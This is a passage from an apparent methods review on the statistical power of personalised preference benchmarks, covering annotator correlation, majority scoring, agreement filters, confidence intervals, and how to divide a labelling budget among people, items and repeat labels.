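A researcher could also extract the contested pairs from a mixed test. About 4,700 mixed pairs would contain the 940 contested ones, so this still takes fewer pairs than a test that scores every mixed pair. The two systems sometimes differ on the uncontested pairs in this example, which adds noise but no gain. However, the researcher needs separate labels to identify the contested pairs, because if the same labels both select and score the pairs, careless answers can make an ordinary pair look contested.

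Finding the informative prompts during the test is harder. Lee tried collecting a few judgements on each type of prompt, then using the rest on the types where the two models seemed to differ most. This raised the average power from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench but didn't help on Chatbot Arena.

The 1-point figure is still correct despite dilution, because it is the average gain over all the pairs. A developer who cares only about overall accuracy may reasonably decide that 1 point isn't worth the effort. But the average doesn't show that the gain is concentrated on questions where people's preferences conflict and a pooled model can't match them all.

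### Ten experts and a thousand judgements

The formulas so far assume independent judgements, but several judgements from one person usually have something in common. An expert who likes cautious answers will tend to favour the more cautious system on item after item. If each of m people judges k items, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information is

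effective number = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For 10 experts who judge 100 items each, with a correlation of 0.1, this is

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 10.9 ≈ 92

When the average win rate is near 50%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that individual experts' rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so one expert might choose the new system 34% of the time and another 66%. With a sample of ten experts, the margin of error for the average win rate among experts in general is about 10 points either side, compared with 3 points for 1,000 independent judgements.

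Giving the same experts more items hardly helps. If each judged 1,000 items instead of 100, the effective number of independent judgements would rise from 92 to 99, and it can never exceed 100. With 92, a system needs a true win rate of about 65% for the test to have 80% power. Recruiting more experts would help much more, though it would change how the labelling budget is divided.

This calculation applies when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about people outside the study. If an assistant will serve only these ten experts, the differences among them are part of the result, not a source of sampling error. But in most studies, including Jafari and colleagues' study of three psychiatrists, the researchers want to learn about a larger group.

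Lee found that accounting for correlated judgements had almost no effect on the standard errors in the Chatbot Arena results. But Lee grouped the judgements by prompt, and over 99.9% of the groups contained a single judgement, so the grouping could barely change the standard errors. Grouping by person would be more informative. It might not matter much in Chatbot Arena either, because most users give only a few judgements, but it matters a great deal in a small expert study.

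### Scoring against the majority

Many benchmarks count one response in each pair as correct, usually the one most annotators chose. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. One model correctly predicts every person's choice, and another always predicts A.

| Model | Scored against the majority's choice | Scored against each person's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person perfectly | 70% | 100% |
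| Always predicts the majority | 100% | 70% |

Majority scoring counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the choice most people made, so a model that predicts every person's preference correctly loses points whenever it is right about someone in the minority. If people split 70/30 on 20% of the pairs in a test and agree on the rest, this model scores 70% on the split pairs and 94% overall, while a model that always predicts the majority choice scores 100%. Collecting more pairs would only make the researcher more confident that the majority model is better, even though it predicts individual preferences less accurately.

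The label most annotators choose may not match what most of the population prefers. If three annotators label a pair on which people are split 70/30, at least two of them will choose the less popular response 22% of the time.

Using one automated judge for everybody, as Ali and colleagues did, can cause a similar problem.

Scoring against the majority label makes sense for a model that must give everyone the same answer, and it can filter out careless labels on questions with a clear right answer. A model that adapts to individuals should be scored against each person's own labels, which isn't possible with datasets that don't link labels to annotators, such as HH-RLHF.

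### Filters that remove disagreement

Benchmark creators may keep only pairs on which annotators agree, because disagreement can indicate mistakes or an unclear prompt. The original public release of HelpSteer2, for instance, left out examples with high disagreement. Such a filter also removes many of the pairs on which a diversity-aware method could do better.

Suppose a benchmark starts with 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are split 70/30 and 800 are unanimous. Five randomly chosen people label each pair, and the creators keep only pairs with five identical labels. A split pair survives with probability

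0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.17

so only about 34 of the 200 remain, and the share of contested pairs falls from 20% to 4%. A gain of 5 points on contested pairs is now worth 0.2 points overall, and detecting it would take about 113,000 pairs instead of 7,850. Even this is optimistic, because nearly all the surviving contested pairs carry the majority's label, so a model that predicts minority preferences would be marked down on them.

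Ryan and colleagues filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM in the opposite direction, removing pairs on which the automated judges all agreed. The result was PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that adapt to individual users. The table shows how much data remained after each stage.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena users | Chatbot Arena pairs | PRISM users | PRISM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13,383 | 33,000 | 1,396 | 68,371 (rated responses) |
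| Users with at least five pairs | 1,004 | 10,092 | 1,294 | 52,580 |
| Prompts on which tastes might differ | 353 | 3,927 | 734 | 26,663 |
| Pairs on which the judges did not all agree | 131 | 1,338 | 720 | 16,705 |

Ryan and colleagues also give the final number of PRISM users as 723. The filters should reduce dilution, although language models may disagree about a pair because it is difficult rather than because people's tastes differ. The filters also left a small test set, especially for Chatbot Arena. After setting aside users for training and validation, Ryan and colleagues had 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM users for testing, and tested on only the last 30% of each person's conversations.

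The reward models' accuracies on Chatbot Arena are all consistent with a test set of 284 comparisons. The largest model was right on 203 of them without personalisation, and on 205 when it was also given a written description of each user, inferred from that user's earlier choices. That is a gain of 0.7 percentage points, but each accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points. These margins are close to what the formula for independent comparisons gives, so they probably don't account for several comparisons coming from the same user.

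If the two versions differed in correctness on 10% of pairs, 284 comparisons could detect a gain of about 5 points with 80% power. PRISM's test set is roughly ten times as large and could detect a gain of about 1.6 points. On PRISM, adding the descriptions raised the largest reward model's accuracy by half a point but lowered the middle-sized model's by 1.2 points. Across three model sizes and two datasets, the descriptions helped twice, made no difference once and hurt three times. A small benefit could easily be lost in chance variation here, but we would also expect results like these if there were no benefit.

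A small test set can be enough to detect a larger effect. On the same benchmark, PRISM, Ryan and colleagues also used language models as judges without training them on the preference data. When they gave the largest of these models examples of a user's earlier choices, its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 57.8%, with a margin of about 1.2 points on each figure.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark with a similar name, avoids dilution by using pairs of responses written to differ in how well they suit a particular user. It starts from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered these points and another that avoided them. A reward model gets the pair right if it scores the first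 response higher.

Ma and colleagues gave most of the models they tested only the question and the responses. The best was Gemini-3-Flash, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. When they also gave it the user's list of points, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. They conclude that the pairs have clear answers, and that the models fall short because they can't infer what each user wants.

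The gap shows that the list contains useful information, but it doesn't measure how much people disagree, because each question has one user and nobody asked other users which response they preferred. A response written to avoid what someone wanted to know may be worse for almost everybody. The researchers acknowledge some overlap between personal and general preferences, which would explain why models score much better than 50% without knowing anything about the user.

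Ma and colleagues also write that the two responses differ only in how well they suit the user, but their human ratings also show smaller differences in general quality. On society questions, for example, the preferred responses averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. The difference in covering the user's points was much larger (4.93 compared with 1.49), but a reward model can still gain some accuracy by favoring the response that is more helpful in general.

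The benchmark has between 767 and 1,074 pairs for each subject, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. That margin doesn't include the effect of changing the underlying language model. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 71.2% on lifestyle questions when built on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but 57.5% when built on one with 8 billion. With the smaller language model, this pooled approach beat several personalised methods. With the larger one, some of those methods beat it by about 10 points. A researcher who tried only one of the two could therefore have reached a different conclusion about personalisation depending on which one they chose, however many test pairs they had.

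A study can also include many pairs but few reward models. Ma and colleagues claim that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be for improving a language model's responses. To support this, they ranked six reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the responses they helped produce. The rank correlations were 0.26 when the reward model chose among 16 responses and 0.37 when the researchers used it for training. Randomly ordering six models would give correlations at least that high 33% and 25% of the time, respectively. The researchers defend the rankings by pointing out that each model's accuracy was measured on about 1,000 pairs, but the relevant sample size for their claim is the number of reward models, which was six.

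### P-DPO on 20 and 70 users

Results for P-DPO, an early personalised method, on two samples of PRISM users seem to show a benefit appearing as the test grows. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO by adding a set of learned numbers for each user to the start of the prompt. They compared the adapted model's responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. GPT-4o judged the responses while playing each user, using that person's survey answers and feedback.

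One version of P-DPO learned only from people's choices, without using their survey answers. It won 51.3% of comparisons on a sample of 20 users and 65.4% on a sample of 70. The first sample had 76 comparisons and the second 256. (The second percentage doesn't match a whole number of wins out of 256, though it would fit 170 out of 260.)

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but doesn't tend to raise it, so these results don't establish that 20 users were too few to reveal the benefit. If P-DPO's true win rate in the smaller sample had been 65%, 76 independent comparisons would have had about a 74% chance of detecting it. The range is about 40% to 63% for the smaller sample and about 60% to 71% for the larger one, so the two overlap slightly even without allowing for users who gave several comparisons.

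The samples differed in more than size. Ten of the 20 users were not in the training data, and P-DPO gives such users a shared, generic set of numbers. This version also had no survey answers, so it could not personalise responses for half of the sample. Li and colleagues describe the 70 users as randomly sampled, and a different share of them may have been in the training data.

The scoring rule makes both percentages harder to interpret because it counts a tie as a win for both sides. Two equally good models would each score above 50% if there were any ties, so P-DPO could have scored 51.3% while losing slightly more often than it won. The result from 70 users is better evidence that the method helped, at least as judged by GPT-4o, but the two results together don't show how many users a test needs.

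A very small test can be enough when preferences are simple and strongly opposed. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one, so the two groups disagreed on every pair. On 50 test prompts, P-DPO wrote long summaries for the seven and correctly gave the other three the shortest possible response, a blank one. Few real readers want a blank summary, but the result confirms that the method can learn opposite preferences.

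### When nobody finds a benefit

A null result can mean that the benchmark was too small to detect a benefit, or that there was no benefit. Supporters of diverse data can easily attribute any disappointing result to a small test, but if they blame every failure on the benchmark, no evidence could ever count against the method.

Lee writes that inconclusive evaluations often reflect too few judgements and shouldn't count as evidence that two models are equally good. This warning about small tests is right, but it is easy to misuse. Lee suggests estimating the win margin from a small pilot, then using the formula to calculate how many judgements are needed. In Lee's example, a system wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, which implies that about 731 are needed. But the margin of error with 50 judgements is about 14 points, so the true win rate could easily be below 50%.

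Applying the sample-size formula to the margin observed in a finished test can't show whether the test was too small or the method doesn't work. If the result is not significant, the formula for 90% power will always give at least 2.7 times as many judgements as the test had, even when the two systems are identical. The researcher should instead decide in advance what size of gain would matter and calculate the power to detect it.

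How strongly a null result counts against a benefit depends on the test's power. Suppose someone thinks a method is equally likely to gain 1 point or nothing. In the earlier example, a test with 1,000 mixed pairs has 17% power, so it misses a real 1-point gain 83% of the time. When there is no gain, it correctly gives a null result 95% of the time. A null result should therefore lower the probability of a real gain only from 50% to 47%. With 7,850 pairs, a null result should lower it from 50% to 17%.

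When a small test does find a significant gain, the measured gain also tends to be too large. With 1,000 mixed pairs, the standard error of the gain is 1 point, so a measured gain must be about 2 points or more to be significant. A method with a true gain of 1 point reaches that threshold only when chance makes its measured gain at least about twice the true gain. Its significant gains will average about 2.5 points, compared with about 1.1 points in a test with 7,850 pairs.

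This exaggeration reaches readers if researchers publish mainly their significant results, or try several settings and highlight the best. A series of small studies could then report gains of 2 or 3 points from a method that truly improves scores by only 1. Low power is therefore a reason to doubt large reported gains as well as null results.

### Reading a confidence interval

A confidence interval can distinguish a method with no useful effect from a benchmark that can't measure it. For the difference in accuracy between two systems on the same pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

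measured gain ± 1.96 × sqrt(d / number of pairs)

where d is again the share of pairs on which the systems differ in correctness. In the illustrative results below, d is 10% and a gain has to be at least 1 point to be worth having.

| Mixed pairs | Measured gain | 95% interval | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | −1.8 to 2.2 | The test can't tell whether there is a worthwhile gain |
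| 10,000 | 0.2 points | −0.4 to 0.8 | Any overall gain is too small to matter |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 0.2 to 1.4 | There is a gain, but it may be too small to matter |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 1.2 to 2.4 | There is a worthwhile gain |

The first two results have the same measured gain, and neither is significant. Only the second is evidence against the method, because its whole interval lies below 1 point. If the true gain is zero, a benchmark needs about 7,850 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-point gain, the same number it needs to detect a 1-point gain.

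The confidence interval must also account for the number of annotators. One way to do this is to draw random samples of annotators, keeping all of each person's judgements, and measure how much the result varies between samples. Drawing individual judgements instead would treat ten experts with 100 judgements each as 1,000 separate people. If the correlation between judgements by the same expert were 0.1, the interval would then be about a third of its proper width.

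An interval applies only to the quantity that the benchmark measures. If the benchmark scores everyone against the majority, a narrow interval around zero doesn't show that a model fails to predict individuals. An overall interval can also hide a useful gain on contested pairs. The second result above has an upper limit of 0.8 points overall, which would still allow a 4-point gain on contested pairs if they make up 20% of the test and the method changes nothing else. The researcher should report an interval for the contested pairs too. With 2,000 contested pairs and a measured gain of 1 point, that interval would run from about −1.4 to 3.4 points, which rules out the 5-point gain from the earlier illustration but not a 3-point gain.

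## How should a labelling budget be divided between people, items and repeat labels?

Adding pairs and adding people both narrow a confidence interval, but a researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Each label can be used for a new pair, a second opinion on an old pair, or a check on whether someone would give the same answer again. Some studies of how to divide a budget recommend one label per item and others as many as 100, mostly because the labels were meant for different purposes.

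### Dividing 10,000 labels

Suppose a researcher can buy 10,000 labels to compare two systems that are equally good overall, so any two labels would match 50% of the time by chance. One person's choices on two different pairs favour the same system 55% of the time. Two people judging the same pair agree 60% of the time, and one person judging the same pair twice gives the same answer 80% of the time.

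These rates show where the variation in the labels comes from. When the average win rate is 50%, the variance that two labels share is half the amount by which their agreement exceeds 50%. Differences between people therefore have a variance of 0.025, and differences between pairs 0.05. The 80% rate implies a shared variance of 0.15, which leaves 0.075 for a person's stable taste about one particular pair. A single label has a total variance of 0.25, so the other 0.10 is noise. The variance of the measured win rate is then

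variance = 0.025/people + 0.05/pairs + 0.075/(person–pair combinations) + 0.10/labels

The table applies this formula to six ways of spending the budget. The fourth column shows the standard error of the estimated split in opinion on a single pair when the true split is 60/40. A pooled model makes some error in estimating one person's average preference between the systems, and the last column shows how much of that error partial pooling would remove.

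| Division | People | Win rate: standard error (points) | One pair's split: standard error (points) | Error about a person removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs, one label each | 500 | 0.85 | 49 | 69% |
| 1,000 pairs, ten people each | 500 | 1.08 | 15 | 69% |
| 100 pairs, 100 people each | 500 | 2.38 | 5 | 69% |
| 5,000 pairs, the same person twice | 500 | 0.92 | at least 35 | 59% |
| 10,000 pairs, one label each | 50 | 2.29 | 49 | 96% |
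| 10,000 pairs, one label each | 10 | 5.02 | 49 | 99% |

The precision of the win rate depends most on the number of people. Cutting the group from 500 people to 10 makes the standard error six times as large, even with the same number of labels and pairs. A group of 10 would also reveal only its own preferences, not how common they are. Asking 10 people about each pair reduces precision much less than cutting the whole group to 10, and gives the researcher a rough idea of how opinion divides on each pair. Asking 100 people about each pair gives a good estimate of that split, but only for 100 pairs.

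Only the fourth division includes the repeat-label test, but the test doesn't need the whole budget. Suppose 8,000 labels go to new pairs, 1,000 to second opinions from other people, and 1,000 to repeats by the same person. The gap between the two agreement rates (80% and 60%) then has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to show that much of the disagreement is stable. The standard error of the win rate rises only from 0.85 to 0.87. However, a small sample of repeats can't show which pairs people disagree about.

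### One label per item

For ranking systems, the evidence favours labelling many items once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied this in machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned the marks into a score. The data covered 181 documents, with 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, judged every system's version of each document.

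The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They measured stable ranking probability, the chance that every significant difference in one study points the same way in another study with the same design. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In the 10,000-label illustration, the same choice makes little difference because halving the number of pairs raises the standard error only to 0.88.

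How translations were assigned to raters mattered more. When one translator judged all the systems' versions of a document, the German rankings were about twice as stable as when the researchers assigned translations without restriction. This is because a lenient translator then raises every system's score, not just the scores of the systems they happened to receive. A researcher who compares a pooled model with a diversity-aware one should likewise have the same person judge both.

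Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per item, and they warn that the recommendation may not hold for untrained raters or other tasks. Their simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators, so a stable ranking doesn't show that a different group would agree with it.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, provide better evidence about the number of people. For each task and rating method, they recruited 60 crowdworkers to judge summaries of 100 news articles. Each person judged summaries of five articles, and three people judged the summaries of each article. They then fitted a statistical model to the ratings and used it to simulate other designs. With 100 articles and three judgements per summary, statistical power fell sharply when only a few annotators supplied all the judgements.

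Steen and Markert found that, for the same number of judgements, giving each annotator a separate set of articles was always more powerful than having several annotators judge the same ones. For example, 300 judgements of each system can come from three people judging 100 articles each or from 60 people judging five each. The second design is better because it includes more people. These results support collecting fewer labels per item, as Riley and colleagues' results do, and also show that the labels should come from many annotators.

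The average scores ranked the systems reliably even though agreement between annotators was low. On coherence, Krippendorff's alpha for individual ratings was only 0.22, but when the researchers split the data into halves with no annotators or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96.

Few published studies let readers check for this problem. Steen and Markert examined 95 human evaluations of summarisers from 2017 to 2019, and 58 did not report how many annotators they used in total. Of the 37 that did, 25 used five or fewer. Using few annotators can also produce false positives. In simulations with three annotators and two equally good systems, standard tests that treated the judgements as independent found a significant difference about 40% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

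### Many labels per item

The case for many labels is strongest when the researcher wants to know how opinion is divided. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They simulated a good model by drawing its answers from the human ratings, and a worse model by also replacing some of those answers at random. They looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to tell the two models apart at the 5% significance level.

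They repeated this with a dataset of toxic comments, in which each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. In the table, accuracy is how often the model's most common answer matches the humans' most common answer. Distribution error is the average absolute difference between the model's and the humans' shares of each answer. Both simulations kept track of raters across items.

| Dataset and measure | Ratings needed, 30% of answers replaced | Ratings per item | Ratings needed, 20% replaced | Ratings per item |
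|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | more than 50,000 | none sufficed |
| DICES, distribution error | 1,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 2,500 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Toxicity, distribution error | 1,000 | 20 | 2,500 | 10 |

Measuring the distribution error took fewer ratings in total than measuring accuracy, but more ratings per item. One rating per item was best for measuring accuracy on the toxicity data, as in the ranking studies, but measuring accuracy on DICES required 40 ratings per item.

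The 1,000 ratings for DICES cover only 10 conversations, which would be a risky benchmark for real models. The simulated errors were random, so the worse model was worse everywhere and any 10 conversations could reveal it. A real model may fail only on certain subjects, and 10 conversations could easily miss those subjects. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the human raters did, so part of the benefit of more ratings came from estimating the models' answers more precisely.

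Some of the need for many ratings comes from the choice of measure. Suppose people split 60/40 on a pair, and one model correctly predicts 60% while another predicts 100%. With one label per pair, the label share is always 0% or 100%. The correct model's average absolute error is then

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

and the other model's is only 0.40, so the wrong model looks better. With ten labels per pair, the errors are about 0.12 and 0.40, and the correct model wins easily. But if the researcher squares the errors, the correct model wins even with one label (0.24 against 0.40). Single labels can therefore show which model predicts probabilities better on average, provided the measure rewards honest probabilities.

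### Labels for training

These studies dealt with testing, but *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) is about training. It used ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset with 100 annotators per item. Kohli fine-tuned a small language model on 2,179 items, using the share of annotators who chose each label in random samples of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Kohli then tested the model on other items against the shares from all 100 annotators.

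The number of annotators needed depended on what the model had to learn. Ten per item gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in how closely the model's probabilities matched people's answers, measured by KL divergence. Learning which items divide people most took 20 to 50 annotators per item. Kohli measured this by the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement, which was 0.64 with all 100 annotators and 0.49 with majority labels.

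Kohli also tried label smoothing, which makes every training label less certain by the same amount and requires no extra annotators. It brought the model's probabilities closer to people's, but the correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49. A model can therefore have about the right level of confidence on average without learning which items people disagree on.

The number of items stayed at 2,179, so going from 10 annotators to 100 raised the total from 21,790 labels to 217,900. The experiment shows when extra labels on the same items stop helping, but not whether a developer with 21,790 labels should label 2,179 items ten times each or 21,790 items once each. The shares are also anonymous, so the model can't learn anything about individuals from them.

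### Replacing an annotator with a model

A researcher who can't afford more people might use a language model as an annotator. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether this is justified. The test repeatedly samples items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the language model's label. The model passes if agreement falls by no more than a set margin, normally a tenth of the human disagreement.

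The test often needs only about 100 items. In simulations with four possible labels, it accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human annotators when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. With two possible labels, as in a forced choice between responses, it accepted only 82% with 200 items.

Real datasets with low human agreement needed more items to give a stable result. When the number of items rose from 200 to 300, the test statistic changed by no more than 0.05 for any model in the 20 datasets. That is still enough to change many decisions. In one comparison on DICES, seven of 11 models were within 0.05 of the pass mark.

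On six low-agreement datasets, panels of three and ten annotators gave the same decision in 49 of 55 cases. Omar and colleagues conclude that three labels are sufficient in practice. But the test drew new panels each time from everyone who had labelled an item, which on DICES was 123 people, so this comparison doesn't show that collecting three labels per item is enough. The simulations are more relevant, because the test still accepted 96% of the better models with 200 items and only three annotators per item.

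The test also checks only whether a model preserves what annotators have in common. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version that rejects a model if it makes the labels either less or more consistent. With 300 items, this version accepted only 52% of simulated models that were exactly as accurate as the humans.

Testing groups separately also requires more labels. Four models passed on DICES as a whole, but only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, with scores just below the pass mark. Collecting three labels on each of 100 items takes 300 labels, and collecting three from each of five racial groups raises that to 1,500.

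### Matching the labels to the aim

The right number of labels per item depends on what a study is trying to measure, as the two studies of DICES show. Omar and colleagues use panels of three because they test whether a model preserves the annotators' shared judgement. Pandita and colleagues need 40 to 100 ratings per conversation because they compare models with the full range of opinion.

To rank systems for a broad population, a developer should collect one label for each of many items, spread the work over as many people as recruitment costs allow, and add a few repeat labels.

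To estimate the spread of opinion on individual items, the developer needs several people to label each one. Two labels per item are enough to measure average disagreement across a dataset. Ten can give a rough estimate of how opinion splits on each item, and ranking items by how divided people are may take 20 to 50, if Kohli's result holds for preferences.

None of the five studies tests how to divide a budget for learning individuals' preferences. The partial-pooling calculation and Cai and colleagues' experiment both support collecting many labels per person. Some methods, such as PReF, also need several people to judge the same pair, so a dataset with one label per pair may be unsuitable for them even if it is ideal for ranking systems.

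### An experiment to isolate the value of diversity

To find out whether diverse annotators improve a model, a researcher would have to vary the mix of annotators and the size of the dataset independently. One way is to recruit two groups of 500 people whose stable preferences differ, and match each person in one group with a partner in the other. Partners label the same 20 pairs of responses. The researcher can then build a training set from either group alone, or replace half the members of one group with their partners. This changes the mix of people but keeps the prompts, responses, number of people and number of labels the same.

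The two groups together supply 20,000 labels. From these, the researcher can make training sets of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 labels for each mix by including 50, 150 or 500 people with 20 labels each. A second version of the two smaller sets could keep all 500 people and use only two or six labels from each. Comparing 50 people who give 20 labels each with 500 who give two each would show whether adding people or adding labels per person helps the model more.

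The researcher trains a pooled model and a diversity-aware one on every dataset, starting from the same language model. She should repeat each training run with different samples of people, since one group of 50 may be unusual. About 1,000 repeat labels would show whether one group is more careless than the other. As a further control, she can shuffle the annotators' identifiers in the mixed datasets, which keeps every label but breaks its link to a person. If the diversity-aware model does just as well with shuffled identifiers, its advantage doesn't come from learning about individuals.

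The test should use contested pairs and people who were not in the training data. A separate panel of 20 people, ten from each group, could label 200 candidate pairs twice, which takes 8,000 labels. The researcher keeps the contested pairs, meaning those on which the two groups hold stable opposite preferences. Each test person then labels ten contested pairs for scoring and ten other pairs, from which the diversity-aware model learns that person's preferences. The pooled model should also be trained on the labels for those other pairs, so that neither method has more information.

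If the people in the test set split evenly on every contested pair, a pooled model, which gives everyone the same answer, will score 50% regardless of whose labels it was trained on. A model can only do better on these pairs by adapting its answers to each person. Diversity could still help or harm the pooled model on other pairs, so each person should also label ten uncontested pairs, and those results should be reported separately.

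The test needs enough people as well as enough pairs. Suppose the mixed training set raises the diversity-aware model's accuracy on contested pairs by 5 points, and the two versions of the model differ in correctness on 30% of labels. If these differences have a correlation of 0.05 within one person's labels, detecting the gain with 80% power takes about 140 people. Detecting that the gain is 5 points larger with 10,000 training labels than with 1,000 takes about 270 people, because both gains are uncertain. With 270 test people, the whole experiment would use about 37,000 labels, less than a quarter of the number in HH-RLHF.
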